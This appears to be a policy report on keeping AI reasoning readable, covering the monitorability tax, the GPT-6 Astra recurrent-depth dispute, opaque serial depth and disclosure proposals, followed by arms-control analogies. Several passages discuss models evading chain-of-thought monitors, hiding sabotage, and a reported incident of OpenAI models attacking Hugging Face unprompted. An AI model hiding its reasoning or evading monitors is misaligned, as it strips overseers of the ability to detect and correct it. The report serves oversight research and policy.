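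## What happened when developers were asked to keep AI reasoning readable?

The draft treaty's research restrictions have not been put into practice. AI companies do have some experience with a narrower restraint, on designs that would let a model reason at length without writing the reasoning down. In July 2025, researchers from rival companies asked developers to take care with such designs, and in January 2026 an industry body made recommendations. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that it described as substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors.

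### A request to weigh the costs

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had the support of people who would later disagree in public. Its authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

The paper asked only that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. A developer whose new architecture lacked a monitorable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed" and, if it released the model, would record the decision in the system card. Nobody promised to avoid any technique. The paper also warned against firm promises, because some training that shapes the chain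 of thought might turn out to make models safer.

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that models need to write down long reasoning, and may also tend to write down reasoning they could have done in a single pass. A new architecture could remove the need, and training that rewards or penalises particular reasoning could weaken the tendency. Developers could therefore adopt a rule against architectures that allow long reasoning without text, or a rule against grading the contents of the chain of thought during training. A company can keep either rule while breaking the other.

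### The monitorability tax

In autumn 2025, Delaney, Guest and Araujo described readable reasoning as a collective action problem. If readable models are less efficient, no company wants to be the only one building them. They used the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or efficiency a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. The size of this tax largely determines which of their three levels of agreement is needed.

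Nobody could measure the tax, because no opaque model had yet outperformed the best models that reason in text. The available figures were guesses. The median in the informal poll was tenfold, and one author thought coordination would probably fail above about threefold.

The same author wasn't sure that a temporary success would help. A few more years of readable reasoning would give researchers time to study models they partly understand and use them for safety work. But if the agreement then collapsed, developers could immediately use all their chips on the newly permitted architectures. If the restraint had imposed a tenfold efficiency penalty, and efficiency normally triples each year, the jump would equal about two years of ordinary progress. A restraint on techniques therefore needs a plan for how it will end as much as a compute cap does.

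*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains why the guesses vary so much. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so a model that reasons in text discards a great deal of information at every step. On the other hand, transformers train efficiently because they process all the tokens in a passage in parallel, which a recurrent model can't do. Human writing also contains a huge amount of reasoning in words, and no similar supply exists in vectors. Customers and developers value readable reasoning because it helps them find out why a model made a mistake.

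The essay leaves open whether opaque models will win, but argues that companies probably would not accept the disadvantages of readable models for long if opaque ones turned out to be much more capable. For now, the difficulty of training opaque models helps keep companies from adopting them, which an agreement would otherwise have to do.

### The industry's recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published on 27 January, recommended a version of each rule. It advised against training chains of thought to "look nice". It also said that, all else equal, developers should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) gives similar insight. The brief added that other considerations might override either recommendation.

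The brief gave an easy example, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the chain of thought much harder to read. It didn't cover what a developer should do about a large gain that would make the reasoning slightly harder to read, or how to measure either change. A company could follow the brief in good faith and still adopt an architecture that its rivals considered dangerous.

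The training rule was closer to what developers already did. Korbak and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, wrote that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers without directly grading the reasoning. But a developer can break the rule by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists cases in which the chain of thought was mistakenly included in the grading. It also says that grading only the answer can still affect the reasoning, because the same model produces both.

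Outsiders would have trouble checking the training rule. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny would pressure companies to tidy them up. A rival would therefore need private access to training records to learn whether a company was following the rule.

The rule's wording also matters, because some training on the chain of thought may make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no direct reward for fooling one. They tried it on three research models that had become less monitorable, and all three improved. A ban on any training of the chain of thought would forbid this method, but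 a ban on training against a monitor would allow it. If the method works on frontier models, it could reduce the monitorability tax. However, none of the three models had become less monitorable because of a change in architecture, so the results don't show that training can make up for a more opaque design.

In March 2026 there still seemed to be time to settle such details. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models could do little to alter their written reasoning on request, and called this limitation reassuring.

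### Restrict the design or test the result?

In August 2026, Hubinger proposed an outcome-based rule in an online discussion of how to ban neuralese. He argued that companies' reports on the risk of misaligned models depend heavily on the claim that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors noticing. That claim depends on readable reasoning.

Under his rule, a company would use a model internally only if a monitor could still catch it attempting difficult sabotage, even after testers tried hard to help the model succeed. The monitor could read the chain of thought, inspect the model's internals or use any other method the company used in practice. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger thought that people who disagreed about the value of chains of thought could accept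 the same test, since a company that had found a better way to monitor its models could prove it. He suggested starting with a joint statement or a transparency commitment, and admitted that deciding how hard the testers should try was probably the trickiest part.

A participant who preferred an architecture rule replied that the test would come at the worst time. The company would already have spent a great deal on the model, and its staff would want to use it. They would argue about whether the testers had been fair and whether improved monitoring was good enough, and the company would tend to ship the model in the end. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating a very expensive training run, so the participant expected companies to settle for a halfway measure, such as a little extra training to repair the score.

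The evidence might also come too late. The first model with a new architecture might be about as easy to monitor as earlier models, but the architecture might let unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation. Researchers would need several generations to notice this, and by then the company might depend on the architecture too much to give it up.

Someone, apparently Hubinger, replied that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next model once there is clear evidence of harm. Without that evidence, safety staff would have to ask colleagues to give up a promising design because of a prediction.

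Other participants disagreed about which rule would cover the right models. One favoured Hubinger's test because an architecture rule would miss the extra unwritten reasoning that larger models can do without a new architecture. Another thought that ordinary models would drift towards unreadable text whatever anyone decided, but gave perhaps a 25% chance that architectures with unlimited unwritten reasoning would become a problem. That participant still favoured banning these architectures because they could quickly become much more dangerous and a mathematician could define them precisely.

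An architecture rule applies when a company can still change a design cheaply but doesn't know how much harm it will do. Hubinger's test provides better evidence, but at a point when changing the design is expensive. The rule's supporter suggested adopting both, so that fewer doubtful models would reach the test. That seems sensible, though companies would have to share their architectures as well as their test results.

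### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. A model with recurrent depth sends data through some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data then pass through eight layers instead of four, so the model can do more computation before it writes each token.

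According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But neither the 2025 paper nor the industry brief included a red line. Adler was describing an expectation that many safety researchers shared, and OpenAI had never signed an agreement making it a rule.

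Many of the critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI profited from a little looping, its competitors would probably copy the method and take it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Peter Wildeford pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

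Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, but said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. As Astral Codex Ten explains, this amounts to saying that looping is just another way to add layers, which developers had done for years without protest. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

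This is a good reply to objections to recurrence itself, but it doesn't address the worry about precedent, because adding ordinary layers makes a model bigger and more expensive, while a developer can add loops without adding parameters. Loops still use compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more processing before each token and more tokens, which gives it a reason to limit the number of loops.

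Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well their models can be monitored, and that he now warned against a race toward models that can't be. A few days after his first reply, Pachocki (2026) called in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

### What OpenAI disclosed

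OpenAI made the kind of disclosure that the 2025 paper had requested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Astra's system card, where OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also says there that Astra can do far more tasks without a chain of thought, and has much more control over its chain of thought, than earlier OpenAI models. The limitation that OpenAI had found reassuring in March had largely disappeared by September.

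Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* also reports a more encouraging result from the same tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor. That comparison is hard to interpret if Astra is also better at avoiding notice. OpenAI said it was looking into other ways to monitor the model, including monitoring its internal activity.

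It isn't clear how much of the decline came from the architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed that Astra is a looped model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. It suggests that looping contributed, but the tendency of smarter models to write less down may have contributed too.

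OpenAI's own research supports parts of both arguments. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026 with Pachocki among its authors, found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. It also found that ordinary progress in predicting text has the same effect, and that further training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

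Other developers have seen signs of the same trend. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although still legible, and Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. So an architecture rule might slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it, even if everyone followed it. This counts in favour of Hubinger's test, which would apply whatever caused the loss.

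### How much can a model do before it writes something down?

Pachocki's defence of Astra relied on a measure of depth. Opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do between readable steps, is an attempt to give such claims an exact meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who defined it, also published a program that calculates an upper limit on this depth for any neural network.

A rule based on this measure has to specify what counts as a readable step. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research count text as readable if the model learned to produce that kind of output from material humans can understand. The developer also must not have added outputs that lack a meaning humans can understand, or altered the model so that its words stand for a different kind of data. Because this definition doesn't take ordinary post-training into account, it can help enforce an architecture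 rule but not a training rule.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximate formula:

depth = layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ tokens + 17)

Each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. For the hypothetical model used earlier, with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 100,000 tokens, the bracket comes to 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model's depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Looping multiplies the depth by the number of loops, and reasoning in vectors multiplies it by the number of steps taken without text.

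| Version of the 60-layer model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 5,160 |
| All layers looped twice | 10,320 |
| All layers looped six times | 30,960 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors | 5.2 million |

Redwood Research knows of no open model with an ordinary chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A limit of 34,000 would easily exclude the model that reasons in vectors. It would also allow the looped model six loops but not seven, although the seventh changes nothing important. Negotiators could define a ban on full neuralese fairly easily, but any limit on looping would be somewhat arbitrary.

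The depth of open models has grown so slowly that Redwood Research considers a doubling equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. Pachocki's "factor of two" could therefore be a large step by past standards, even if Astra is much closer to GPT-4 than to a neuralese model.

The measure is imperfect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long chains of very small calculations, which Redwood Research attributes to a flaw in the measure's definition. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 also has unusually high depth for its number of layers, and Redwood thinks some concern is justified in that case. A treaty would need someone with the authority to settle such cases, or companies would blame every high score on the definition.

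### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks companies to let outsiders see what they are building and how they trade off performance against monitorability, but not to give up any architecture.

Companies would regularly report the depth of their near-frontier models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would also cover internal prototypes that are general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage. This would partly address the objection that evidence arrives only after a company has committed to a design.

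Companies would also share what they knew about monitorability, and outside experts would check the results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Finally, each company would publish a policy on risky architectures, explaining how it identifies them, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it balances performance against monitorability. Companies would also indicate roughly how much they were investing in these architectures, for example by disclosing the share of their research compute devoted to them.

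Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, without evaluators seeing the architecture itself, if staff also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. That would protect trade secrets better than the code inspections in the draft treaty, but it would rely more on people telling the truth, so it suits companies under one legal system better than rival states.

Companies already do some of this reporting. Davies and Bearman checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for five indicators of monitorability. Each indicator appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five. The companies also used different tests, so nobody could say with confidence whose models were the most monitorable. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file the kind of reporting the 2025 paper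 requested with the EU's AI Office.

Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would help with the collective action problem. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of preserving it without evidence that the others are doing the same. In terms of the stag hunt, good disclosure could make a developer more confident that its rivals are showing restraint. It would have less effect on a developer that stands to gain from moving first.

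### From October to December

The industry didn't agree on an architecture rule in the months after Astra's release. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been working towards such a rule, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were joint first authors of the 2025 paper.

Balesni said the three had been pressing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, and Korbak said he believed he was dismissed because of his warnings about it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Understanding AI reports both accounts without deciding between them. Either way, the dispute shows a practical difficulty for agreements between companies. Balesni said the work required him to talk to outside organisations every day,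 and staff who do this need to know what they are allowed to share.

In an open letter, the three asked for more than the 2025 paper had. They wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they shouldn't go ahead with developments that reduce it further. This rule is based on outcomes and makes no exception for large gains in capability.

OpenAI didn't adopt that rule. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported in the system card that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to reverse the decline. He accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

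But outsiders did gain some access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, which will place a team of six inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable, which is close to what Hubinger wanted to test. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi thinks the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

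### How much can one case settle?

The Astra dispute is weak evidence about binding agreements, because no company had broken one. OpenAI had only a recommendation to follow "all else equal", and the options weren't equally efficient. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Avoiding the technique would then take two to ten times as much compute. That range includes the threefold increase above which one of the policy paper's authors expected coordination to fail. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute Astra saved, so the increase in its case might have been smaller.

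Developers also have less demanding ways to keep some monitorability. The Russian business magazine Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more compute. A developer could choose how much extra compute to use for each task, and might use it for sensitive work but not for ordinary customers.

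The case does show how little rivals could see. A developer chooses a model's basic architecture before its main training run, but the public first heard about Astra's from an anonymous source shortly before release, so detection probably took months. If OpenAI's competitors had been holding back on condition that everyone else did, they would have kept holding back all that time. Better reporting might have shortened that delay, so the episode is weak evidence about whether companies would keep an agreement that outsiders could check.

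It is unclear whether the norm failed. Kahn reports OpenAI's claim that it limited looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable. OpenAI might have gone further if fewer researchers had cared about the issue, or it might have stopped because more loops weren't worth the extra computation. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to use full latent reasoning, but this may be because nobody has made it work well at scale. A restraint is tested only when developers have a working technique that they would benefit from using.

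Readable reasoning is also an unusually favourable case for restricting a technique. A developer that gives it up bears part of the harm, because it loses some ability to supervise its own models, and its customers may complain. Companies would have less reason to hold back from a method that made models cheaper without making them harder to oversee. The developers were also all American, and companies in rival countries would have less reason to trust one another's evaluators.

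The next few generations of models will provide better evidence if developers publish the models' depth. If depth stays near its present level after looping has become easy and profitable, the norm is probably having some effect. If depth doubles with each release, companies that want to keep reasoning readable will need to agree on a numerical limit.

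## What do earlier agreements on dangerous technologies show?

OpenAI never signed an agreement about model architectures, so the dispute over Astra doesn't show whether a binding one would last. Governments and scientists have restrained other technologies for much longer. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) name the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons among the models for the cap they propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If scarce inputs are easier to restrain than methods, agreements that limited an input should have held better than agreements that banned a technique.

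| Restraint | In force | Who joined | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | 191 parties | Nuclear weapons, mainly through checks on nuclear material |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | 198 parties | Making and trading chemicals that destroy ozone |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for long-range missiles |
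| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Defences against missiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | About 190 parties | Making and keeping biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | 193 parties | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 1974–1975 | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | Some experiments that join DNA from different organisms |
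| Norm against heritable genome editing | Since about 2015 | Scientists, backed by many national laws | Pregnancies from embryos with edited genes |

### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country needs large, specialised plants to make either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to have nuclear weapons. The treaty's other members promise not to acquire them and to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras.

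Countries can keep their nuclear power stations, so most of them give up little by complying with the treaty. Policing it also takes little inspection time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent just over 14,000 days on site in 2023, at more than 1,300 locations, which is equivalent to about 38 people on duty every day worldwide.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. It has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of such an amount within a month if the material is ready for a weapon, within three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, and within a year if the uranium needs more enrichment. These deadlines roughly match the time needed to turn each material into a bomb. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have about a day to detect that a site with 10,000 H100s had begun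 a run that would break the draft AI treaty's cap.

The IAEA's safeguards work best on material that a country has declared. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years when they learned, after the 1991 Gulf War, that it had a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both the protocol and a basic safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024. Even so, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could vouch only for declared material in 61 states, because it was still checking whether they had undeclared material.

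Iran shows how long a party can hold out against inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Two decades later, Iran still hadn't given a credible explanation. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by May 2026 Iran hadn't let inspectors into them, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Inspectors can report obstruction, but other governments have to decide how to respond.

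Countries can stay out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or leave it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The treaty is only part of the reason, since some governments had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them and others couldn't afford a bomb or didn't want one.

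The treaty also commits the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and many other members resent how little they have done. The review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. New START, which limited the Russian and American arsenals, had expired that February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). An AI agreement that left most of the world's chips in two countries could cause similar resentment.

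The analogy between plutonium and AI chips fails in two ways. Businesses everywhere use AI chips, while very few have any use for plutonium. And 8 kg of plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1970, whereas the best-known estimate is that training methods become three times as efficient every year. If bomb designs improved that fast, inspectors would have to lower an 8 kg limit to 33 grams after five years.

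### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success among restraints on an input. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and several related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved, governments moved to a full phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and 2010 in developing ones. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries stood to lose suppliers and customers. A fund made joining cheaper for developing countries by helping them pay for new equipment. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Members have since phased out about 99% of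 the chemicals covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

The protocol has had at least one serious breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although no country had reported making any since 2010. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. The cheating did not appear in official reports, but researchers could detect it because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where any country can measure them.

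A secret training run releases nothing that foreign scientists could sample. AI developers also have no substitute for chips, whereas refrigerator makers could switch to other coolants. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a few illegal factories could only delay its recovery. But a single secret AI project might do enough harm to cancel out everyone else's restraint.

### Missile launchers and warheads

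SALT I limited objects that satellites could count. Its *Interim Agreement* barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, if they retired older launchers. Neither country would admit inspectors, but both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

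The United States gave up little by complying with SALT I. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, explains that the country had no plans for more land-based missiles. Its one active programme was to fit existing missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). These let one missile carry several warheads to different targets, and SALT I didn't limit them.

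*US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, estimates each side's forces year by year. The table adds up its figures for missiles on land and in submarines.

| End of year | U.S. launchers | U.S. warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
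| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 2,380 | 9,582 |

Between 1972 and 1987, the combined number of American and Soviet launchers rose by 7%, while the number of warheads nearly tripled. With bombers included, the American total rose from 7,601 warheads to 13,002 and the Soviet total from 2,573 to 10,442. The Pentagon published lower figures, but they show the same trend.

The negotiators could have tried to ban MIRVs. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon argues that they could have monitored a flight-test ban without inspectors. He thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapons. By 1970 the United States had MIRVs ready to deploy, while the Soviet Union hadn't begun testing its own. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Krepon says Washington offered a ban with conditions it knew Moscow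 couldn't accept, including on-site inspections.

American officials blamed the Soviet Union for the failure to agree on a MIRV ban. According to the briefing notes, Moscow wanted to limit the production and deployment of MIRVs rather than their testing, but wouldn't accept the inspections that a production limit would need. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. He also admitted that Washington didn't want to give up its only funded programme for countering the Soviet build-up, which fits Krepon's account better than the notes do.

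The American lead in MIRVs was short. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs became a real threat to America's land-based missiles. A developer that is ahead on recurrent architectures has a similar choice between helping to ban a technique that only it has mastered and profiting from it until rivals copy it.

Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, rejected as a myth the idea that MIRVs could no longer be banned after testing because inspectors would have to look inside the missiles. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, gives him some support. Under the treaty, once a country had tested one type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, and neither side could have more than 1,320 (EBSCO, *SALT I and SALT II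 treaties*). This rule made it possible to count MIRVed missiles by satellite, but it came after both sides had deployed thousands of extra warheads.

SALT I also shows why definitions matter. The Soviet Union wouldn't agree to a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the United States announced its own. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced and could carry six warheads. The two countries had, however, agreed not to enlarge their silos "significantly", and settled that this meant by no more than 10–15%. The draft AI treaty uses the same word for gains in capability, and its negotiators would need a figure too.

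A compute cap without limits on algorithms would repeat the main weakness of SALT I, which capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each. MIRVs took 15 years to raise the average number of warheads per launcher from 1.6 to 4.4. If training methods improved threefold each year, they would exceed that gain in one year. Banning new training methods would also be harder than banning MIRVs. Negotiators in 1970 knew which technique they were discussing and could observe missile flights, but AI developers test new methods indoors, and many of the methods a ban would need to cover don't exist yet.

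### A technique ban that mostly held

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as SALT I. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100. The treaty also banned some types of missile defence entirely. Neither country could develop, test or deploy a system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

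Neither side deployed one while the treaty lasted, although they argued in the 1980s over how much research on space-based defences it permitted. The Soviet Union broke another rule by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty ended only when the United States withdrew in 2002.

The ban on missile defences held partly because any reliable system would have needed tests that satellites and radars could detect. Both governments also had a reason to want the ban, since a good defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. A ban on certain AI architectures could give developers a comparable benefit if they value readable reasoning, but satellites could not detect violations.

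### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Joining required little change from the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

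In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the biological weapons programme to British intelligence. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The case supports Scher's view that insiders are the best source on covert projects, but it also shows that tens of thousands of people can work on one for years before an insider talks.

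Governments spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Members must declare their chemical weapons and relevant chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of weapons declared. Compliance was expensive for countries with large stockpiles because destroying them safely took decades.

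Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international investigators concluded that it used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury that used a Novichok nerve agent. Members didn't add Novichoks to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, but a general clause already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Negotiators could write an AI technique ban the same way, with a list of techniques for routine inspections and a general rule for unlisted ones.

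Inspections probably account for part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but the weapons differ too. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war. A biologist can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from one vial, so the size of a country's stock today is a poor guide to what it could have next month. A training algorithm is more like the bacteria, because anyone who has it can copy it for free.

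### When scientists restrain themselves

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have ignored it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own version of the rules in 1976 and required its grantees to follow them.

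The moratorium lasted seven months and affected a small number of laboratories, most of which depended on public money. Pressure on the rules grew once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet approved. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. AI companies are more like the teams racing to clone insulin than the laboratories under the original moratorium, because they depend on investors who expect a return.

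The norm against heritable genome editing lasted about three years before somebody broke it. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

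Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. Whistleblowers help only if they think others should know and have somewhere to report. He also needed no rare equipment, so no supplier could have stopped him.

Yet He Jiankui's breach didn't start a race, and no other scientist announced a similar birth in the next few years. An edited baby gave no country or company an advantage over its rivals, so others had no reason to follow. A developer that broke a ban on an AI technique might gain a much better model, which would give other developers a strong reason to break the ban too.

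### Technologies that governments gave up

Governments have also dropped many technologies with little help from treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments gave up plans for nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost and danger. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

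Governments probably give up dangerous technologies more often than people think, because abandoned plans get less attention than new weapons or stay in secret archives. Later observers may also assume that a government gave up a technology because it would never have worked, when the real reason was a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments.

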